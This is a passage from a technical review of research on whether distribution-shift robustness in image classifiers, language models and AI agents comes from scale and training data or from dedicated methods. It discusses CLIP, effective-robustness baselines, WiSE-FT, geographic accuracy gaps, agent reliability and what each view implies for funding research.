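To test how training on captions affects robustness, they needed pictures with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training pictures. For 94% of these, the text included the class name. They then trained CLIP-style models on these pictures with their captions, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with their labels. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

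The best caption-trained network scored only 31.5% on ImageNet, so the comparison can't rule out an effect of language that appears only in better models. A second experiment used 14.8 million captioned pictures from YFCC, on which CLIP training does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from these pictures without any text, by matching altered copies of the same picture. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection. The two had similar effective robustness, so a model could get most of CLIP's robustness from the pictures with hardly any use of language.

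In more than a hundred experiments with different caption wordings, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have for the same drop in accuracy. Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet pictures had little or no effective robustness, which is evidence against the contrastive loss being the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the more varied training pictures were the main cause.

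The argument is weakest on size, because Fang and colleagues ran no new experiment on it and relied on the subsampling studies, which used far fewer than 400 million pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) helps to fill this gap. It reports that CLIP models trained on several web collections, from about 12 million to 2 billion pictures, are robust to the usual ImageNet shifts, while those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures are not. A collection about a thirtieth the size of the original CLIP's can therefore give some robustness if it comes from a source other than ImageNet.

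Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, went further and designed a small dataset. They chose 100 ImageNet classes, added over 50,000 hand-labelled pictures, and drew the rest from three other collections. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million of these pictures was about as accurate and as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. The comparison somewhat favours the smaller dataset, since all its pictures concern the 100 classes in the test, while CLIP has to cover everything on the web. Feuer and colleagues also measured robustness as average accuracy under shift, which is reasonable here only because the two models had similar ordinary accuracy. Even so, a well-chosen dataset gave similar results with less than 1/160 as many pictures.

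### Whether the models had already seen the shift

If a training set already includes drawings, a test on drawings may not involve much of a shift. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, more than three times the improvement that DeepAugment and AugMix brought to the same network. But people post many pictures of drawings and toys on Instagram. Without access to the training pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R differed much from the model's training data.

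They put more weight on pretraining with ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million labelled pictures, roughly ten times the usual number. This cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%, about the same improvement as on ordinary photographs. The contrast suggests that Instagram helped because it contained renditions. But the comparison isn't clean, because the Instagram collection was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K and was used with a different network.

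Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues later tested this directly on LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They first looked for near-copies of pictures from ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes. They found near-copies of 3.1% of the sketches in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training data, recognizing about 35% of those with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

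They then removed the closest pictures from a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures, to which they had added ImageNet's training set:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train CLIP from scratch on what remains.

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data took out 8.3 million pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explained only about five points of the roughly 36-point advantage.

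This was good evidence that CLIP had not simply memorized the test, but many drawings remained in the training data. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the procedure might delete similar sketches of dogs and leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that removing every drawing would require a nearly perfect way to recognize drawings.

Some of the same researchers then built a strict filter. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They set the classifiers to discard doubtful pictures, aiming for 98% of each group to be correct. The filter showed that at least 6% of the pictures left after the earlier deletions were renditions. It also yielded 57 million photographs and 16 million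 renditions for new training sets. These are the average accuracies of CLIP models trained on sets of equal size, on test sets cleaned with the same filter:

| Training set of 57 million pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, the model lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. More photographs didn't solve the problem. At every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million pictures, the model trained only on photographs did less than half as well on most rendition tests as one trained on a random sample of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data gives an illusion of generalization, and their evidence is strong for renditions.

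The same experiment had a different result for photographs taken under unfamiliar conditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. The 2023 study had also found that these three test sets were no closer to LAION than to ImageNet, and that deleting the closest matches changed accuracy by less than half a point on each. So the advantage on new photographs seems to come from varied photographs rather than near-copies of the test images. LAION may still contain many of the odd viewpoints that make ObjectNet difficult, but nobody has a filter for those, and they are much harder to define as a category than drawings.

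Training on varied photographs also helped a little with renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on them, but training on renditions was still much more efficient.

### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Another way to avoid overlap is to invent shifts that web pictures are very unlikely to include. Li and colleagues did this with the six distortions in LAION-C. To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, they measured the distance between collections of pictures in a network's internal features. LAION-C was about 70 units from LAION, while ImageNet-C was only about 40. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of unfamiliarity, because a distortion can be hard simply by hiding the object, but the two results together are fairly convincing.

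Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and compared them with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes. The best model far outperformed the best person on pictures covered in stickers or geometric shapes and on pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the one that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. As recently as 2020, people were much better than models on this kind of test.

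This is the best evidence that current models can handle some changes they haven't seen. It doesn't show how much of that ability comes from the data, since the 58 models also differ in size and architecture. An earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ones on natural shifts but generally no better on the other kinds it tested. Training on varied web pictures doesn't seem to protect a model against every kind of change.

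### How the baseline changes the gain

The size of CLIP's gain also depends on which test set counts as standard. This is usually ImageNet, which puts a model trained on web pictures at a disadvantage because it differs from the model's training data. The trend line then predicts a low score under shift, which the model easily exceeds.

Shi and colleagues deal with this by using two standard tests, one for each source of training data. If x is accuracy on the first and y is accuracy on the second, the expected accuracy under shift, β(x, y), comes from

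logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

This replaces the trend line with a plane, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

An invented example shows why the second test matters. Let w₁ and w₂ both be 0.5 and let b be −0.3. All four of these models lie exactly on the plane:

| Model | ImageNet test | LAION test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet model, weaker | 50% | 30% | 33% |
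| ImageNet model, stronger | 70% | 50% | 53% |
| LAION model, weaker | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| LAION model, stronger | 50% | 70% | 53% |

Of the two models that score 50% on the ImageNet test, the LAION model is 20 points better under shift. Of the two that score 50% on the LAION test, the ImageNet model is 20 points better under shift. But effective robustness calculated from both tests together is zero for every model.

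The real results follow this pattern closely. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on 15 million LAION pictures and tested them on four shifts, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The models' effective robustness averaged 6.0 points with ImageNet as the only standard test, and zero with both standard tests. For models trained on YFCC, it fell from 2.6 to 0.8. The plane also fits far better than the line, with R² for the ImageNet and LAION models on ImageNet-R rising from 0.22 to 0.98.

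Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers once all the relevant accuracies are taken into account. That is correct under their definition, but the data may still have made a difference. They drew their LAION test set from LAION itself, at least 8% of which consists of renditions. A model that can recognize drawings will probably score higher on such a test, so the plane will count part of that ability as ordinary accuracy. The measured gain disappears even though the model recognizes just as many drawings.

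The two baselines therefore suit different decisions. The baseline that uses both standard tests is better for finding out whether a training method adds anything beyond the data, but it removes much of the effect that someone choosing training data wants to measure. It also requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out models with private training data, and it assumes that the two standard tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test.

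### Keeping the robustness that pretraining supplies

Later training can undo some of the benefit of well-chosen data. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of their own task. In one test with a large CLIP model, retraining only the final layer on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on five natural distribution shifts from 73.3% to 71.8%.

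Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. It keeps a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and averages the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned model's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Wortsman and colleagues recommend setting α to 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no extra compute to run.

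Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a useless one. It works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Why it stays high is still an open question. When only the final layer changes, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the two models' outputs, and it seems to help because the models' predictions complement each other.

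WiSE-FT improved accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, while raising ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife cameras and video frames, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points and never lost more than 0.3 points on the familiar data. But *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* found that interventions that otherwise work can fail on some datasets when there are few labelled examples.

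WiSE-FT counts against the view that only scale and data matter, because it improves robustness without adding any images. Wortsman and colleagues also found that small changes in the fine-tuning settings had large effects on accuracy under shift, and that the best settings couldn't be identified from accuracy on the target task. A developer who looked only at target-task accuracy could easily lose robustness gained from the pretraining data. However, the method needs a robust model to start from, and part of its measured gain depends on the baseline. For models pretrained on LAION, Shi and colleagues put WiSE-FT's average effective robustness at 8.3 points when the baseline uses one standard test and 4.7 when it uses two. They draw no firm conclusion from the second figure, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of an averaged model.

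### Scaling or intervention

One argument for counting the choice of data as scaling comes from CLIP's origins. Radford and colleagues were trying to build image models that transfer to many tasks, and they examined robustness, among other things, afterwards. Captions made it practical to train on varied pictures without giving each one a class label. A collection of 400 million web pictures is almost certain to be varied, so size and variety tend to grow together. Any laboratory trying to build a more capable image model might have collected the same data without thinking about distribution shift.

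The gain did come about that way, but scale is a poor explanation for it. If scale were the cause, datasets of the same size should give similar robustness, yet two sets of 57 million pictures gave accuracies of 17.8% and 39.6% on renditions. The set that did worse on renditions did slightly better on photographs, so a laboratory that filtered its data to improve ordinary accuracy could easily have chosen the set that gave less robustness.

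It would also be inconsistent to count DeepAugment's distorted photographs as robustness research but a deliberate choice of real drawings as scaling. Everyone in this dispute counts data augmentation as a robustness intervention, and augmentation only changes the training pictures. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions also changes only the training pictures, but it uses real ones. This raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point, so both relative and effective robustness went up.

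The best reply is that a model trained on drawings isn't robust to drawings, because they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Strictly speaking, this is right, and it applies equally to a model trained and tested on noise. The objection matters little to a developer who knows that users will upload drawings and wants the model to recognize them, but it matters a great deal to one who can't predict how the inputs will change. For that second developer, the relevant evidence comes from benchmarks with shifts that the training data doesn't cover, such as LAION-C and perhaps ObjectNet, where the gains are harder to trace to any particular choice of data.

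It therefore makes sense to classify the work by what the researchers varied. Collecting more pictures from the same source is scaling, and in the experiments so far it has left effective robustness unchanged. Choosing among sources to improve accuracy under shift, as Feuer and colleagues did, is robustness research by any definition that includes augmentation. CLIP's training set fits neither category neatly, because its size and sources changed together and nobody chose the pictures with distribution shift in mind.

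## Which kinds of robustness improve as models become more capable

AI laboratories will keep making models more capable whether or not anyone funds work on robustness, so both sides of the debate need to know how much robustness improves as a result. If a kind of robustness rises steadily with capability, separate research on it mainly makes the improvement come sooner. If it stays flat or falls, waiting for more capable models won't help. The evidence differs between kinds of robustness, and it now covers language models and AI agents as well as image classifiers.

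### Correlations with general capability

Ren and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their capability score for a chat model is a weighted sum of its results on 12 benchmarks:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The z's are the model's results, rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The weights w are the ones that spread the models' scores out most, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Without that limit, scaling up the weights would always increase the spread. Llama-3 70B scores 4.58, Llama-3 8B scores 1.10, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56.

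The capabilities correlation compares the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on a robustness test. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on the test. Two models are each one place off, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. That would be high, given that the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average and the mathematics sections of the two main US college admission tests correlate at 81.5%.

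These are the main results, with ImageNet accuracy as the capability score for the two image tests:

| Test | What it contains | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | 97.9% |
| Gradient-based image attacks | Tiny pixel changes computed against each model | −41.8% |
| ANLI | Text examples that fooled earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Text with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
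| AdvGLUE++ | Similar text, altered with stronger attacks | 45.8% |

For ANLI, people wrote examples of logical inference over several rounds, looking for ones that the best models of the time would get wrong. It is the closest language equivalent to ImageNet-A, and capable models now do well on both. AdvGLUE alters questions from an older benchmark, GLUE. Scores on the original questions already correlate with capability at 61.7%, so the alterations barely change what the test measures. Resistance to attempts to get past a chatbot's refusals had mildly negative correlations with capability.

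The most likely explanation for the contrast is that some of these tests are fixed and others adapt to the model being tested. ImageNet-A's photographs were hard for ResNet-50, and a better classifier that makes different mistakes will get many of them right. A gradient-based attack uses each new model's internal calculations to search for images that model gets wrong, so a better classifier is tested on a new set of images.

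The ImageNet-A result favours the view that robustness follows from capability. It comes from an unlikely source, since two of the paper's authors, Hendrycks and Basart, had helped create ImageNet-A as a robustness test. Anyone who developed special methods for the test after 2019 would have been working on a problem that general progress was about to solve.

### What the correlations leave open

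A rank correlation depends heavily on which models are included. The image-attack result comes from 63 classifiers that had all received adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In such a group, the models trained most heavily against attacks will tend to be both less accurate and more resistant. The −41.8% may therefore reflect a trade-off within one training method, and it is weak evidence of what happens as ordinary classifiers improve. The chat-model results come from only 26 models, so few that two unrelated rankings would often show a correlation anywhere between about −40% and +40%.

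Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If five models scored 10.1%, 10.2%, 10.3%, 10.4% and 10.5% on a robustness test, in order of capability, the correlation would be 100% even though the best model was almost as fragile as the worst. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well as the correlation.

A high correlation between capability and robustness also cannot show that direct work on robustness would fail. It is measured across models that laboratories chose to build, most of them without any special effort to make them robust. DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by more than ten points, but one such model among dozens would barely change the correlation.

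Whether a property appears to improve with capability can depend more on the measure than on the property. Ren and colleagues give the example of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, has a 98.5% correlation with ImageNet accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error has a 15.2% correlation. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as accuracy rises, which the other measure omits. Accuracy under shift and effective robustness differ in much the same way. Ren and colleagues add that early work on image corruptions proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers moved away from them.

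A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good test either. A benchmark with random answers would have a capabilities correlation near zero, but improving scores on it would be pointless.

### What larger datasets did for image models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 existing image models on nine qualities. Three are kinds of robustness, each measured as the fraction of its ordinary accuracy that a model keeps under adversarial attacks, under the corruptions in ImageNet-C, or on images in other styles such as paintings, sketches and silhouettes. The other six are accuracy, the number of parameters, calibration, even treatment of the classes, attention to the object instead of the background, and reliance on shape instead of texture.

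To isolate the effect of training data, Hesse and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on ImageNet and on the much larger ImageNet-21K. The comparison covers 14 convolutional networks and 16 transformers, a newer type of network:

| Quality | Convolutional, ImageNet | Convolutional, ImageNet-21K | Transformer, ImageNet | Transformer, ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
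| Robustness to attacks | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Robustness to corruptions | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to other styles | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0026 | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |
| Even treatment of classes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Attention to the object | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Reliance on shape | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

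Most qualities improved, as the data-centred view predicts. The exception is the transformers' robustness to attacks, which fell from 0.21 to 0.17 as a fraction of ordinary accuracy. Their absolute accuracy on attacked pictures also fell, from roughly 17% to 14%. But the statistical evidence for the fall in robustness is weak (p < 0.2), and the convolutional networks showed no decline. The evidence for the transformers' gains on corruptions and other styles is only slightly stronger (p < 0.1).

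Adversarial training had a much larger effect than extra data. In 11 matched comparisons, it raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.52, while accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Someone who mainly fears attacks gains far more from adversarial training than from a bigger dataset, but many other users would not accept the loss of accuracy.

Some changes improved one kind of robustness while reducing another. Models that learn from pictures and captions together, such as CLIP, kept all of their ordinary accuracy on other styles (1.00, compared with 0.56 for standard models with the same image network), but were less robust to attacks (0.10, compared with 0.18). A modern training recipe that runs for 600 passes through the data barely changed accuracy (0.80, compared with 0.79). It raised robustness to attacks from 0.12 to 0.47, but lowered robustness to other styles from 0.52 to 0.31 and robustness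 to corruptions from 0.50 to 0.06. The last figure is so low that it needs independent confirmation, but even without it, the recipe shows that robustness can change a great deal while accuracy barely changes.

Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness to attacks were positively correlated across all 326 models. This finding and that of Ren and colleagues can both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the studies covered very different populations of models. Hesse and colleagues included mostly models without adversarial training, and they also divided accuracy under attack by ordinary accuracy. More accurate classifiers may tend to resist attacks slightly better without being trained to, while among classifiers trained to resist attacks, greater resistance lowers accuracy.

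### Bigger networks and steadier answers

Newer studies often find that capability, measured by accuracy, predicts robustness better than model size does. *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance* (2026) shrank images to find the size at which recognition became unreliable. Across 20 architectures, the more accurate models stayed reliable on smaller images, and accuracy explained this better than parameter count did. Among models that analyze tissue slides, *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.55 between parameter count and robustness, even though the largest models were more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. It attributes the differences in robustness mainly to model design and to pretraining on suitable data.

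Some theory gives a reason to expect larger models to be more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses transformers that learn a task from examples in the prompt, when an adversary can change the task. In a simplified linear model, the largest change that the network can withstand grows with the square root of its capacity, so doubling the tolerance takes four times the capacity. Tests on 21 pretrained language models showed the same general tendency, with diminishing returns for very deep networks. The quantitative result does not yet cover the attention mechanism that real models use.

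Other studies find that larger models are less robust than smaller ones. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that this is generally true of CLIP models under common image alterations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, on 847 difficult questions. When researchers overlaid text on the pictures, the 2-billion-parameter version changed 25% of its answers, while the 4-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions changed 49%, 39% and 39%.

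A changed answer isn't always a worse one, however. On a second benchmark, the larger models' answers changed more often both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The smallest model got only 36% of the difficult questions right to begin with, and a model that makes little use of the picture will give steady answers because changes to the picture barely affect them. The instability is still a nuisance for a user who needs the same answer from two slightly different pictures, but it doesn't show that the larger models would be less accurate on the altered pictures.

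The clearest evidence against relying on size comes from shortcuts, the misleading associations that many popular test sets leave out. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) enlarged ordinary classifiers and measured their accuracy after several shifts. Size made no difference on birds with misleading backgrounds or on tumour slides from a new hospital. On satellite images, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped, but larger models brought no further gain. Generative classifiers, which learn what the pictures in each class look like rather than only how to tell the classes apart, did better, and their advantage didn't come from having more parameters. This is the kind of evidence needed to justify treating robustness as a separate research target, because the shifts are natural and the gain comes from a different way of training.

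### Household objects around the world

Geographic shift is perhaps the most practical natural shift studied across many models. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects: DollarStreet, with 38,000 from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 from six regions. The people who took the photographs also labelled them. The models ranged from ResNets to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion captioned pictures.

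Accuracy on DollarStreet closely tracked ImageNet accuracy (R² of 0.93), but with a slope of only 0.53. A model ten points better on ImageNet was about five points better on DollarStreet, compared with about 14 or 15 points better on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Progress on the usual robustness tests therefore greatly overstated progress on ordinary household objects.

The average also hid differences between regions. On DollarStreet, accuracy on European pictures rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on African ones, and the gap between regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and better scores on the standard tests didn't predict a smaller gap. Larger models and larger training sets didn't narrow the gap on either dataset. If anything, they seemed to widen it, but Richards and colleagues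 say the error bars are too wide to establish a trend.

Someone who expects scale to solve the problem can reply that a lag is not a plateau, and the arithmetic of percentages gives this reply some force. In the following invented example, each improvement multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor in both regions:

| Model | Africa | Europe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
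| Odds multiplied by 4 | 17.4% | 30.8% | 13.4 |
| Odds multiplied by 100 | 84.0% | 91.7% | 7.7 |
| Odds multiplied by 1,000 | 98.1% | 99.1% | 1.0 |

The accuracy gap nearly triples and then almost disappears, although the odds of a correct answer in Europe stay about twice those in Africa. A model that recognizes almost nothing can't have a large gap, so part of the tripling on DollarStreet reflects the weakest models' low accuracy in every region. ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Results on GeoDE also fit the pattern. One ordinary transformer classified 65% of GeoDE's pictures correctly and had a gap of 4.9 points, while on DollarStreet it classified 23% correctly and had a gap of 17.1 points.

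The reply is weaker as practical advice because it gives no date by which the gap will close and assumes that improvements will keep multiplying the odds equally, which they may not. *STAMP* (2026) used a 1,600-picture version of DollarStreet and found that ImageNet accuracy still ranked models in nearly the same order as accuracy on household objects, with a rank correlation of 0.902. Better models improved on every income group but gained more points on richer households. Some of the measured gap may come from the labels. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabelled DollarStreet by what each object is used for, correcting mistakes and giving culturally specific items their proper names.

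Direct methods had mixed success. AugMix narrowed a ResNet-50's gap between regions from 15.2 to 14.2 points on DollarStreet and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE, but most of the other interventions helped on one collection and hurt on the other. Retraining only the last layer of a transformer on DollarStreet's training pictures was more promising. The gap on DollarStreet fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points and average accuracy rose from 23% to 77%, though much of that rise probably came from learning DollarStreet's own categories. The GeoDE results are better evidence because the model had never trained on GeoDE's pictures. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6. A small amount of well-chosen data thus narrowed the gap, which much larger general datasets had not done.

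Language models are similarly uneven. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tests regional knowledge in local languages. The best frontier model was 12.4 points more accurate than the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. But accuracy fell by about the same amount in both groups, an average of 14.5 points for frontier models and 14.4 for open-weight models, when questions moved from widely documented regional facts to facts found mainly in local sources. The drop may reflect a lack of knowledge more than a lack of robustness, since a model can't recall a fact it never encountered, whatever its general skill.

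*MultiGlobeQA* (2026) similarly found that every model answered geographical questions about high-income regions more accurately. The gap was 1.0 to 5.8 points when models worked from memory, and supplying the correct background facts widened it to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. But the supplied material contained about twice as many relevant facts for high-income regions, so the test can't separate unfamiliarity with a region from a shortage of evidence about it.

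### AI agents when conditions change

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the GAIA benchmark, which has 165 open-ended tasks involving the web and files, and 26 tasks with verified answers from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Their main conclusion is that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

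The overall reliability index averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and only the last of these concerns changed conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness in three ways. They make tools fail with a probability of 20%, change the format of the tools and data, and reword the instructions without changing their meaning. For each change, the score is

R = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1)

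Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to tool failures and format changes. Rewording the tasks lowered scores more, and the effect varied widely between models. The newest models were generally slightly more robust. Most frontier models handled rewording well on the customer-service tasks, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. A plausible reason is that customer-service tasks allow few courses of action, while slightly misreading an open-ended question can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing.

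These robustness results favour the capability view more than the headline finding suggests. Robustness on GAIA was one of the few measures that clearly improved with newer and more accurate models, and scores for two of the three kinds of robustness were already nearly perfect. But the disruptions tested were mild. Rabanser and colleagues note that they left out others, such as a reorganized database or a new version of a tool, so the near-perfect scores may only mean that the test was easy.

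The ratio R doesn't measure effective robustness. Suppose one agent completes 50% of tasks normally and 45% after rewording, while another completes 90% and 81%. Both have R = 0.90. If typical agents with the same normal accuracy completed 40% and 86% after rewording, the first agent would be five points above expectation and the second five points below. These differences can't be calculated from R alone, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't fit the trend across agents that would be needed. Because R is capped at 1, it also hides any improvement after a change.

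Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Each agent tried every task five times, and a task it completed with frequency p contributed (2p − 1)² to its outcome consistency score. Five successes or five failures count as 1, while three successes out of five count as 0.04. All the models scored low, and smaller ones often matched or beat larger ones. Weak models have an advantage on the hardest tasks because constant failure counts as perfect consistency. Even so, a user can't assume that a strong agent will complete a task again after completing it once.

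Predictability measures how well an agent estimates its chance of having succeeded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. They also got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the customer-service tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA. The remaining shortcomings are real, but they aren't evidence about distribution shift.

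Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent would succeed every time, but argue that current agents are far from that point and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing. Of two agents that complete 80% of tasks, one might always fail on the same fifth while the other fails at random. A company could keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. This is a good argument for measuring reliability separately, but a weaker one for separate research on improving it, since reliability may still improve with general progress.

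### Easy questions asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that solve very hard problems can also be trusted with easy ones, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Each of its 544 questions belongs to a family of four close variants, and a model earns credit for the family only if it answers consistently across the variants and on repeated tries. The top five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

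Part of the drop from 97% to 86% is unavoidable. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only about 89% of the time, and requiring more answers would lower the figure further. The drop is therefore no sign of unusual fragility. The strict score also measures both consistency, by repeating a question, and something closer to robustness, by changing it slightly. The distinction may hardly matter to a company that wants to automate a task, because either kind of failure means that somebody has to check the work.

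The results considerably support the claim that the problem is a lag. Kelly and colleagues also scored models on whether they got a family right on at least one try, and measured the gap between this score and the strict one. The gap was 7.6 points for the best model and 80.1 for the worst, so stronger models were much more dependable. The researchers wrote the questions in May and June 2026 and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. By November, the leading models answered nearly all of them correctly on the first attempt.

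Progress looks least assured in visual perception. Perceptual errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about things that people see easily, also found consistent weaknesses. Better reasoning won't necessarily fix these, because a model that misreads a picture reasons from a false premise.

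Higher scores on the same questions won't settle the matter either, because the exam, like ImageNet-A, is a fixed collection of earlier models' mistakes. Later models can stop making those mistakes without becoming dependable in general. A better test would repeat the search for failures on each new generation of models and record how much harder the failures are to find.

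## What each view implies for funding

The value of a grant for robustness research is how much more robust it makes models than they would have become anyway. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how robust models would become without the grant and whether new training methods can make them any more robust.

### If robustness follows scale and data

A funder who holds this view should expect little from new training methods. Most interventions in the ImageNet testbed provide little or no improvement over the trend line on new photographs, and the next method probably won't either. But the funder shouldn't pay for scale either, because AI companies already spend so much on larger models that one more training run would hardly change anything.

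Research on training data is a better use of the money. A laboratory that chooses data only to improve ordinary accuracy can leave out the data a model needs to handle a distribution shift, as the experiments with CLIP and renditions showed. Finding out which data improves robustness helps everyone who later trains a large model.

New natural test sets also remain valuable, because anyone relying on scale needs to know where it isn't working. Progress on household objects lagged behind progress on the usual robustness tests, but nobody could see how far until researchers had collected photographs from around the world. Test sets also become less useful as models improve, and the best models now leave little room for progress on ImageNet-R.

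Work on measurement deserves funding for a similar reason. Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of baseline can determine whether a model trained on web images appears robust. A funder who relies on the wrong baseline can't tell whether scale is making models more robust.

Even on this view, robustness methods deserve some money where no trend line exists. One such case is tumour slides from a new hospital, where colour augmentation helped.

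### If methods can add robustness of their own

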